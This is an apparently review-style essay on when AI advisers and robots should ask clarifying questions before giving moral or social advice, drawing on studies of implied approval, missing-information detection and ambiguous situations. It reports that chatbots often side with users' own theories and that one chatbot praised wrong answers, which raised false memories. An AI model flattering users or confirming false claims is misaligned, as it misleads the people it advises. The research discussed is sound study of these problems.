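The evidence supports all four predictions, but it is weakest for the effect on people's own moral views, which worries the researchers most. Both groups heard the same command this time, so the command alone can't explain the difference. But no group heard the command without a reply, so the question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less so. Jackson and Williams therefore conclude only that their method reinforced the norm against stealing or at least avoided weakening it.

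The comparison also favors the new method, because the video with the question stops before the robot would have refused. In the journal version, Jackson and Williams (2022) accept that showing the refusal might shrink the difference, though they doubt it would remove it. The test also covers only commands with no permissible reading, so nobody rated the robot that assumes the plastic vase is meant.

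### What a question implies

Jackson and Williams explain the effect using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to be relevant and to say no more than they need to. The same goes for questions. If a robot would refuse to steal either box, it doesn't need to know which one the man means. Listeners assume it asked for a reason, and the obvious reason is that it is willing to steal one of them.

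A question can also carry an assumption in its wording, which linguists call a presupposition. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to read their partner's messages. "When are you going to read them?" presupposes that the user will read them, and a user who answers with a time accepts that assumption. "What makes you consider it?" presupposes only that the user is considering it, which is already clear. The δ-Clarify rule against assuming unmentioned facts would exclude the first question. It wouldn't exclude the robot's question about the cash boxes, because the man had mentioned the theft himself, so checking a question's wording is not enough.

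*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes that presuppositions can introduce new information as well as repeat what both sides already accept. They can also change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then had most of them answer 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

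Participants who did not answer the misleading questions later reported false memories on 10.8% of the five misleading points. The misleading wording alone roughly doubled the rate, to 21.6% in a written survey and 26.8% with a scripted chatbot, and the difference between those two was not significant. The rate rose further, to 36.4%, when a chatbot used a language model to confirm and praise people's answers, including wrong ones. In moral advice, a badly worded question could therefore add a false fact to the user's account without the user lying.

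### From robots to chatbots

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot's clarification question makes an act seem more acceptable. The robot results probably apply only partly to chatbots. A robot that asks which box to steal seems ready to steal, whereas a chatbot adviser that asks whose money the user took implies only that the answer could affect its verdict, which is often true. Such a question is misleading only if no answer would change the verdict, as with an attempted poisoning.

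The first part of the remedy, checking the verdicts before asking, therefore suits an adviser too, but it is harder for an adviser than for the robot. The robot has a short list of objects and a fixed list of forbidden actions with no exceptions, so it would refuse to destroy a notebook even if the owner wanted it shredded. An adviser has to imagine the possible answers and allow for exceptions.

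The second part, leaving the forbidden options out of the question, could do harm. If a user confesses to taking money from their parents, the equivalent would be "Was it your own money, or had they said you could take it?" Both options excuse the user. The robot can safely leave out forbidden options because it will carry out whichever option the person picks. The adviser can't make the user's answer true, so an open question such as "Whose money was it?" is better.

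Chatbots that carry out tasks are more like the robots. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested a method that uses small language models to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Each mistake has a penalty: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear and safe one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. Asking about an unsafe instruction is penalized because someone who insists may get it carried out. Across six model setups, the method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. It refused at once in 849 of 852 decisions and asked a question in the other three.

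Derner's costs don't include what a question implies to the person hearing it, but they could. When an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot refuses instead of asking once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 60%. If implied approval raised the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction from 2 to 4, that threshold would fall to 43%.

Refusing more often also has a drawback. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that language models' refusals contain few hedges or apologies and typically criticize the request or steer the user towards something else. Someone who gets such a reply to an honest question may not explain further. Jackson's thesis reports evidence that the politeness of a robot's refusal should depend on how serious the request is. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) took a related study that had been done with students and repeated it with 200 people online. They again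 found that robots should match their response to the offense, using only some of the strategies that people use.

Chatbots currently seldom ask clarifying questions. In tests reported in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they typically answered more than 95% of questions, including ambiguous ones. The risk of implied approval will grow if developers train them to ask more.

An adviser can make its question less likely to sound like approval by also giving its default judgment, as ClarifyDelphi does. Someone who has just read "it's bad" is unlikely to take "How did you steal the money?" as approval, though they may slant their answer. If the act is serious and few facts could excuse it, stating the judgment first is probably worth some slanted answers. When an everyday act could easily be either acceptable or wrong, a neutral question implies little that is false, and the adviser can wait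 for the answer before judging.

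## Do language models notice that information is missing?

An AI adviser has to notice that a fact is missing before it can ask about it. Most tests of models' moral ability can't show whether a model does this, because they present a tidy dilemma and check only the verdict. For example, a model that assumes a cup of coffee was for an adult will usually give the same verdict as one that considered that it might have been for a toddler.

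Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore scored models on five separate skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why each matters, recommending an action, and naming other information that might be relevant. They found few earlier tests of the fifth skill and cite ClarifyDelphi as a notable exception.

### Twelve published dilemmas

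The first experiment used 12 situations from earlier studies. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product she finds poor and potentially harmful. She must decide whether to criticize it publicly or protect her relationship with the company. The description omits how serious the harm might be, which is an obvious gap to list.

Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) answered the five questions about each situation. Twenty-two lay people answered the same questions for three situations each, and the researchers selected one lay answer per situation. Then 590 raters compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each skill. On average, 72% of the raters who saw the same pair agreed on the winner. With about a dozen raters per pair, random choices would give roughly 61%, so the raters agreed only a little more than chance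 would predict.

The researchers turned these choices into a score for each system using a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. The probability that raters prefer system A's answer to system B's depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. The researchers set the lay score to 0, so a positive score means raters tended to prefer the model's answer to the lay one. DeepSeek scored 0.22 for naming missing information, so raters would choose its answer over the lay answer about 55% of the time (1 / (1 + e^−0.22) ≈ 0.55).

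Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) also did significantly better than lay people on this skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 did not differ significantly from lay people. All four leads are small. Even compared with DeepSeek's answer, the lay answer would be better 45% of the time.

### Twelve new situations with irrelevant detail

Kilov and colleagues suspected that published dilemmas make the task too easy. The people who write them leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what matters. The models may also have seen these dilemmas in training.

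For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them, removing morally loaded words and hiding the relevant features among irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy then chose the best 12. In one, Nguyen holds power of attorney for his terminally ill grandmother, who wants her life support switched off. The story includes her blue hair, the bright white hospital walls and the cold weather, but not whether she was thinking clearly when she made the request.

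This time, 586 raters compared the same six models with new lay answers and with answers from professional philosophers. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash still beat lay people at naming missing information, and several models got worse at picking out what mattered. The table converts the scores for picking out what mattered into the share of raters who would prefer the model's answer to the lay one.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New situations |
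|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from lay people at explaining reasons or recommending an action.

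Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy dilemmas make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the added detail. In the second, the situations were new to the models, the lay answers came from different people, and most of the raters lived in the United Kingdom instead of the United States or Canada. Scores are also relative to the lay answers, so if those were better in the second experiment, every model's score would fall even if the models had done equally well. Showing raters answers to the same situations with and without the irrelevant detail would isolate its effect.

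### What the raters were comparing

Every model received instructions to list missing information, so none had to notice on its own that something was missing. This request also came last, after the model had recommended an action. A model could advise Nguyen to have the machines switched off, then list his grandmother's state of mind as something worth knowing. Raters could give that answer full credit, even though a good adviser would have asked about her state of mind before recommending anything.

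The lay answers represent people in general poorly. The researchers had four to six per situation and kept one, chosen for its substantive moral features and for having the most extensive and persuasive justifications. For the models, they used the first answer. Picking the best lay answer makes the models' lead in the first experiment more impressive, but the researchers didn't pick it for its list of missing information. Someone who was good at spotting gaps but brief about reasons could easily have been excluded. The published margins of error also don't account for how the result would change if the researchers had chosen other lay answers.

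Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have swayed the raters. A model can produce a long, neat list, while someone filling in a survey may write only a few words. But style probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models presumably wrote much the same way in the second experiment, when most of them lost their lead.

Raters judged whether the information might be relevant, which is an easier test to pass than whether it could change the verdict. "The family's wishes" and "any legal obligations" would seem relevant to almost any dilemma. Generic items like these might explain why Gemini was worse than lay people at identifying what mattered but better at naming what was missing. Chance could also explain this result. The second experiment compared seven groups with lay people on five skills, and about two of those 35 comparisons would look significant at the 5%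 level even if there were no real differences.

The philosophers didn't beat lay people on any skill. Either their training doesn't help with these situations, or lay raters don't recognize better answers. If the second explanation is right, the ratings are also a less reliable measure of the models.

### Newer models and a more optimistic reply

Newer models have replaced all six, and no published study appears to have repeated the missing-information test on the newer models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, comes closest, but it tests whether models can pick out what matters. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the moral features of 1,000 situations with and without irrelevant material (extra detail, a short emotional story or an unrelated chat). Each model's two lists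 for the same situation had an average similarity in meaning of 0.80–0.86, compared with 0.57–0.69 for lists about unrelated situations.

Irrelevant material therefore seems to distract these models very little. But the test compares each model with itself, not with people as the 2025 study did, so a model that overlooks the same feature both times still scores well. The researchers note that a generic list would look perfectly stable.

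Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both studies, also co-wrote a broader reply to the pessimists, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It uses MoReBench rather than the 2025 answers. MoReBench is a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Models had covered only about 60–75% of these points.

Zhu and Lazar first gave the models the philosophers' task of writing checklists for 100 dilemmas. Another model then judged how much of the philosophers' checklists they covered. Three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% when they wrote checklists and 68.2–71.9% when they wrote ordinary analyses of the same dilemmas. For four much smaller models, the ranges were 81.2–86.2% and 53.5–58.4%.

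The models' checklists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', even on 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the philosophers. Some of these relate directly to missing information. For example, 371 of the models' unique points were about distinguishing facts from assumptions, compared with 55 of the philosophers'.

Zhu and Lazar then argue that many of the philosophers' points were too narrow. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the points it classified as too closely tied to a single line of argument, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This changed 44% of the points, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

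The rise in scores is hard to interpret because broader points are easier to cover. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. In one dilemma, a user has symptoms that might come from contaminated drugs. The original point was that calming techniques will help more if the cause is a panic attack. The new version requires the response to recognize that the cause is uncertain and to weigh calming techniques against a possible medical emergency. The new version is probably a fairer test of whether an analysis is reasonable, but the original was closer to what a clarification question needs, because it identified a fact that would change the advice.

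When asked for a checklist, the models listed many considerations that they had left out of their ordinary analyses. Zhu and Lazar find this encouraging because the knowledge is there. But it helps less when a user describes a situation in two sentences and wants advice, because that user is unlikely to ask for a checklist first. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

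### Listing gaps on request and asking unprompted

A model that can identify missing information may still not ask for it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave models the age, drinking habits and number of dependents of two patients, and had them choose who should receive a kidney. In one version, the models could answer "I need more information" instead, but they rarely did. They included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, which had all beaten lay people at naming missing information in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment. The contrast isn't conclusive, because the kidney task called for a choice and offered no way to get more information.

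Tests outside morality separate the two abilities more clearly. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either the goal or a necessary fact from mathematics problems. They compare this to asking how many tiles a living room needs while giving only its length. Five models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases when they received only the problem, and in about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to.

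Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. The researchers then compared four ways to get one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask more often. The table shows results for the simplest, a prompt that encourages questions, and the most effective, a new training method, alongside the results from mathematics.

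| Model and instructions | Asks when information is missing | Asks when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, mathematics problem only | About 25% | 0–4% |
| Five models, told to ask if they need to | About 50% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, request only | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, encouraged to ask | 38–47% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88–91% | 5% |

Encouraging Qwen to ask clarifying questions made it ask them almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones. The instruction worked better in mathematics, where a problem either contains enough information or doesn't. Everyday requests and moral situations can nearly always be described in more detail, so simply telling an adviser to ask questions would probably produce many needless ones.

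Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen to distinguish useful questions from others by comparing several possible questions at each point in a conversation and rewarding those that obtained missing details and led to a fuller final answer. Their simulated user cooperated with every relevant question, so the trained model would probably do less well with real people.

The same approach would better test models that give moral advice. Researchers could take a full account of a situation, remove one fact that changes most people's verdict, and give the model the rest without telling it to look for gaps. They could count how often it asks for that fact, and how often it asks a needless question when given the full account.

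The newest models ask somewhat more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities. On information-finding tasks, where users were most likely to leave out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already stated, so counting questions would greatly overstate how often the agents noticed missing information.

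Models also underestimate how much information is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built problems that each required a known number of further facts. On logic problems that required two, models guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking too soon, and telling them the right number only slightly improved their choice of facts. An AI adviser with this habit might learn that a user stole money for urgent medicine and judge the theft without asking whether the user could have reached their parents first. Correct answers can hide the problem, as in an existing medical test where one model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone.

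### Acting on a decisive fact

Even a well-chosen question doesn't help if the model ignores the answer. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested whether nine models act correctly once they have decisive context. The models played agents in three scripted dilemmas. In one, an agent at a financial company has been told to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer about their data.

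Both choices are defensible until more context arrives. In one version, the customer cites a law that authorizes the agent to disclose the details, so it should answer. In another, the agent learns that its internal documents contain errors, so it should send the link. The researchers call their measure Pareto viability:

P = 2c − 1

Here c is the share of trials in which the model makes the choice that the added context supports. The context supports each choice in half the trials, so a model that ignores it and always makes the same choice gets c = 0.5 and P = 0.

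GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 in the financial dilemma, following the context every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, or just over 70% correct. Without the extra context, it almost always disclosed the details, and it sometimes still did so after being told about the errors. If it always disclosed the details when that was right, it must have sent the link in only about 43% of the trials where the link was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26, or 63% correct, in a dilemma about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer.

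Claude seems to have failed because it had a firm preference. In the financial dilemma, Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 failed because they chose almost at random before they were given the extra context, and it didn't reliably make their choices consistent. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent beforehand but made the right choice every time afterward, so it would have gained the most from asking.

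Three dilemmas are too few to show how common each problem is, and the researchers acknowledge that people could disagree about what resolves the dilemmas. The models also received the extra context without asking for it, so the test covers only the last step of clarification.

Models' decisions can also change when the facts stay the same. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one dilemma changed how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points, and the largest difference was 99 points. Adding a user's answer to the description of a situation changes the wording as well as the facts, so a new verdict doesn't prove that the model used the new fact. Researchers could check by giving the model the same answer in several wordings and comparing the verdicts with those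 it gives after an irrelevant answer of similar length.

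## Chatbots that interpret unclear social situations without asking

People often ask chatbots to explain someone else's behavior, such as why a friend hasn't repaid a loan or why a supervisor has turned cold. The answer depends on what the other person is thinking, which the user may not know, so a chatbot that notices it lacks context can't always get it by asking the user. It can still ask for what the user does know, offer several explanations, or admit that the evidence doesn't favor any of them.

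### Twenty-four unclear situations

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships where someone had overstepped. Each prompt described behavior with several plausible explanations that would call for different next steps, and there was no way to check the other person's intention. The researchers sent every prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and got 72 responses.

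In one prompt, the user describes an evening with a woman who laughed at everything they said but left without mentioning another meeting, and asks what that means. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". It treated the laughter as the decisive sign, although she might also have laughed because she was polite or nervous.

By the researchers' count, only 9 of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty open. To qualify, a response had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one reading, and recommend nothing that depended on one. The other 63 showed at least one of these patterns:

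| Pattern | Responses |
|---|---|
| Settled on a single account of what happened or what the person meant | 29 |
| Gave advice that presupposed one reading | 63 |
| Used cautious words such as "maybe" but still favored one reading | 63 |

Of the 29 responses that settled on a single explanation, 20 built on the user's own theory and 9 replaced it with an equally definite one. For example, in response to a worry that a teacher had a low opinion of a student, Claude said the student was "probably reading too much into it".

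Fully open responses were rare, but the published count of nine doesn't quite match the other totals. Claude used cautious words to favor one reading in 22 of its 24 responses, while GPT-4o gave advice that presupposed a reading in 23 and Gemini did so in all 24. At least 69 responses therefore showed one of these patterns, which leaves at most three that were fully open. The nine may be the responses without advice that presupposed a reading, since eight of Claude's and one of GPT-4o's fit that description.

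The researchers had no category for questions to the user, so their counts don't show how often the chatbots asked for more information. At most nine responses could have consisted only of a question, because such a response would have shown none of the three patterns. Others may have asked something after interpreting the situation. Yuan and colleagues published all 72 responses, so other researchers could count the questions.

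### Who tells the story

Half the prompts were first-person accounts, and half were third-person accounts of comparable situations. The chatbots built on the suggested theory in 13 of 36 responses to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 responses to third-person ones. They replaced it with another theory in 3 responses to first-person accounts and 6 to third-person ones. They gave advice that assumed a particular interpretation about equally often for both (32 and 31 responses).

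Yuan and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to support a user who seems personally affected and to take a more detached view of someone else's story. A chatbot that has already taken the user's side would have less reason to ask about a fact that might count against them.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference comes entirely from the prompts about teachers and friends, where chatbots built on the suggested theory in 7 of 18 responses to first-person accounts and none of the 18 to third-person ones. For romance and workplaces combined, they did so in 6 first-person and 7 third-person responses. The prompts also differed in more than the narrator. A published first-person example, about a cold supervisor, ends with "Am I overthinking this?", while the third-person example, about a distant teacher, ends with "What might be going on?" Whoever is telling the story, the first question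 invites reassurance and the second explanations.

A much larger test supports the same conclusion but has a similar problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that retelling posts from r/AmItheAsshole in the third person changed 27.3% of models' verdicts. But rewriting the posts without the forum's vocabulary, while keeping them in the first person, changed 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from rewriting the post rather than changing the narrator.

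### How far to trust the count

The researchers tested the three chatbots in March 2025, so the chatbots are now old. Each prompt was a single message, so the study can't show what a chatbot would have done if the user had replied. The instructions described the chatbots as helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation. Mentioning the ambiguity should have encouraged caution, but the instructions also made interpretation the task.

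One researcher based the prompts on real situations they had encountered, then coded all the responses. The team discussed the coding, but nobody coded the responses independently, and the study reports no agreement statistic. This is a serious weakness because the categories require fine judgments. In one prompt, a friend who hasn't repaid some money may have forgotten or may be avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation, then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with the friend. The researchers counted this as advice that assumed a particular interpretation, because it treated the problem as an awkwardness the friends could repair. But a gentle conversation is sensible in either case, and it is the most direct way to find out which explanation is true.

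The study also treats favoring one interpretation as a fault, but an explanation that nobody can verify may still be more likely than the others. Someone who laughs all evening is probably more likely to want another date than someone who looks at their phone, and a chatbot that refused to say so would withhold something useful. Nobody checked whether the chatbots' interpretations were right, so the study shows how definite they were but can't show how often they misled anyone.

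### What the user knows and what only the other person knows

A clarification question can help with some of these situations, but it helps less than in the coffee example, where the user knows who received the offer. The situations in the table below are from Yuan and colleagues, and the rest of the table is illustrative.

| Situation | What the chatbot could ask the user | What only the other person knows | Advice that suits either reading |
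|---|---|---|---|
| She laughed all evening but didn't mention meeting again | Did you suggest meeting again? | Whether she wants to | Suggest it, and accept her answer |
| A supervisor has been cold in two meetings | Are they like this with your colleagues too? | Why they have been cold | Ask for feedback on your recent work |
| A friend hasn't repaid some money | Have you reminded them? | Whether they forgot | Remind them without assuming a reason |

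The question about colleagues is probably the most useful of the three. The user can often answer it from memory, and has much less reason to worry if the supervisor is cold with everyone. The question about the date is less useful, because suggesting another meeting is reasonable advice unless the user has already suggested one and been turned down.

Clarifying questions are less useful when the user describes someone else's situation. A user who asks about another student's teacher may not know how the teacher treats the rest of the class, so the chatbot would often get "I don't know". It could suggest that the user ask the student instead.

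Yuan and colleagues propose that chatbots separate what the user reported from what the model inferred, offer several interpretations without ranking them too early, and avoid advice that depends on an unverified interpretation. The first proposal would make missing facts easier to spot. A reply that began "You've told me about two meetings, and I'm guessing about the reason" would invite the user to add what happened before the meetings. The second proposal needs care because giving a far-fetched interpretation the same weight as a likely one can also mislead.

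### How often models answer "not enough information"

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole can answer "info" instead of giving a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B the same option. The models could also blame the poster, the other person, both or neither.

The four models almost never chose INFO, but the rate depended on the prompt. The figures below are for 100 unaltered posts, each judged by all four models.

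| Prompt | Responses without a verdict |
|---|---|
| Explain first, then choose a verdict | 0.2% |
| Instructions in a separate system message | 2.0% |
| The post alone, with no instructions or list of verdicts | 21.0% |

The first two figures amount to about one and eight responses in 400. The responses counted in the 21% were not necessarily requests for information, so the higher figure does not by itself show an improvement. The models had no list of verdicts to choose from, so they wrote free-form replies, which another model sorted into the five categories. Under that model's instructions for the forum posts, a reply counted as INFO if it contained only advice or a summary, without any moral judgment. One example reply in those instructions declines to judge and offers communication strategies, without identifying any missing information.

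The sorting model also overused this category. In a comparison with two human raters, it put 40% of replies there, while they put 15–19%. The true share of replies without a verdict was therefore probably well below 21%, and the share that asked the user for a fact was even lower.

Removing the list of verdicts also made the models much less likely to blame the poster. They found the poster at fault in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% when they had to choose a verdict before explaining it. The researchers observed that the free-form replies leaned towards validation and practical advice. A model that doesn't have to choose a verdict may therefore avoid judging the user but be no more likely to ask about the facts.

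The low rates in the first two rows don't prove that the models missed many gaps. Posts had to be at least 1,000 characters long, so they contained far more context than a one-line situation. The researchers also sampled only posts on which GPT-4.1 had already judged who, if anyone, was to blame, which excluded any it had marked INFO. They don't report how often Reddit's commenters answered "info" on the same posts, so the study can't show whether people ask for information more often than models do.

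One published example suggests the models should have asked for more context. A man's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. She asks him to make her tea, and she gets upset when he questions whether she should have it. Three models found nobody at fault and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched to blaming him.

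That sentence adds nothing about what happened. It would be more useful to know whether she had ever asked him to help her avoid caffeine, which would make his question a favor rather than something closer to meddling. None of the four models originally gave the verdict INFO, but their later switch suggests they didn't have enough information to reach a stable judgment.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

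OpenAI has had a written rule about clarification questions since the first version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors. In the next major version, OpenAI told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, which OpenAI explained that users and developers can override, so a company building an advice app on an OpenAI model could turn the questions off.

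The version from OpenAI (2025) illustrates why an assistant should ask with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This is close to the standard behind ClarifyDelphi, which also looks for the assumption that matters most. But the example concerns a misunderstood instruction, whereas someone who asks why their supervisor is cold has made a clear request, and the assistant lacks information about the supervisor.

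OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", about how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer.

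Memory could make some questions unnecessary. A chatbot that remembers an earlier complaint about the same supervisor doesn't need to ask whether the coldness is new. But everything in its memory comes from the user, so it still wouldn't have the supervisor's side. A remembered detail may also be out of date.

Other parts of the new version apply to unclear social situations, though they don't mention asking questions. Newsroom America reports that models should be truthful about what they are uncertain about, and should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Telling the user that the woman who laughed is probably interested is arguably truthful, if "probably" is an honest estimate. But it does less to help the user understand and choose, because it leaves out other explanations the user might weigh.

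*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a particular problem for any rule about asking "when appropriate", because the hard part is deciding when that is. A worked example about the cold supervisor would be more useful than one about checking before deleting files, because reasonable people might disagree about whether the chatbot should ask or answer.

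KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Recent tests suggest that asking clarifying questions is one area where they fall short of it. GPT-5.4 seldom asked for clarification when given Zhang and colleagues' vague requests, and in another study GPT-6 Astra usually asked its simulated users no questions. Neither study covered moral or relationship advice or was designed to test the Model Spec.

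### What users ask for and what they want

Chatbots may give a single interpretation because users ask for one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots personal questions. They distinguish treating the chatbot as an oracle ("Does this text mean that she is upset?") from asking for help with one's own thinking ("What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?"). In two public collections of conversations, users treated the chatbot as an oracle in more than 90% of requests to interpret someone or judge their conduct. Requests about what to do were more evenly divided between the two approaches.

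The researchers also recruited 52 people in the United States who let a language model classify their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 141,000 messages. Participants first reported how they thought they used chatbots, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent type of request. Asking the chatbot to make or approve a decision ranked third in their reports but first in the classified messages. Asking it to lay out considerations without choosing ranked second in their reports but second to last in the messages.

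After seeing the results, participants described how they would like a chatbot to respond to personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do. One wanted models to "work more interactively with me through conversations and questions". Almost half (25) thought they used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much.

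These preferences are some evidence that users would accept more questions, but the timing probably influenced them. Participants had just seen how often they asked a chatbot what to think or do, and some found it uncomfortable. They were also regular users willing to share years of private conversations. Those conversations suggest that they would not welcome more questions, although a person can want a quick answer in the moment and still wish they relied on chatbots less.

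People may also expect answers from a chatbot that they wouldn't expect from a person. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision with a partner labeled as either an AI or another participant. Messages that sought a verdict or decision were more common with the supposed AI (20.0%) than with the supposed participant (11.1%). The partner was a language model in both groups, but its instructions differed, so its behavior may explain some of the difference.

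### Making models less ready to answer

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to make chatbots less like oracles. The first adds the user's goal to the prompt. All seven models gave fewer responses that supplied an interpretation, decision or script when told that users wanted to work the matter out themselves, and the models gave more when told that users wanted a fast answer.

The models could also choose the user's goal themselves from three options: working it out, getting a fast answer, or learning. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that the user wanted a fast answer in 47–58% of cases, compared with 0–8% for four smaller open models. An adviser could avoid this guess by asking "Do you want my view, or help thinking it through?" The user could answer in seconds without revealing anything, and the question would help with nearly any personal problem. A user who chose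 "your view" might still need to answer a second question to supply missing facts.

The second method retrains a model on pairs of responses to make the less oracular response in each pair more likely. Retraining the four open models this way, on about 6,800 pairs, worked about as well as changing the prompt. The retrained models also asked more clarifying questions.

The models that became least oracular received the lowest quality scores from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this to the clarifying questions, which seem less immediately helpful than answers. If developers train chatbots with similar scores, the training will discourage the questions that their written rules call for.

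People disliked the new responses less than one might expect from those scores. In a test with 198 participants, people picked the retrained model's response 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The 53% result was not significantly different from an even split.

The comparison doesn't isolate clarification questions, because a response can avoid being an oracle without asking anything. For example, a list of facts about doctoral programs would be a non-oracle response to "Should I do a PhD?" A chatbot that asks two good questions and then gives a firm verdict would still count as an oracle. Cheng and colleagues want users to make the judgment themselves, whereas ClarifyDelphi asks questions to improve its own judgment.

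### When to answer and when to ask

An answer given without the facts can seriously harm the user. A student told that they are reading too much into a teacher's behavior may not raise a real problem until it affects their grade. Someone told that a date went well may keep messaging a person who isn't interested. Yuan and colleagues add that a coherent story can make an unclear situation feel settled, so the user may stop looking for other explanations. This risk is plausible, but they didn't study users to test it.

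Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. Someone lying awake over a supervisor's tone may want reassurance, and a reply that only asks for more detail can feel like a refusal to help. A question the user can't answer is worse. "What do you think she meant by it?" repeats what the user wanted to know, as did "What are the risks?", which ClarifyDelphi generated for a smoker.

Whether a chatbot should ask a question before answering depends on what would happen if its first answer were wrong. It can answer at once if the user plans to send a friend a friendly reminder about a debt, since a mistake would do little harm. But if the user plans to end the friendship over the debt, the chatbot should first ask whether they have reminded the friend, who may not have had a chance to explain.

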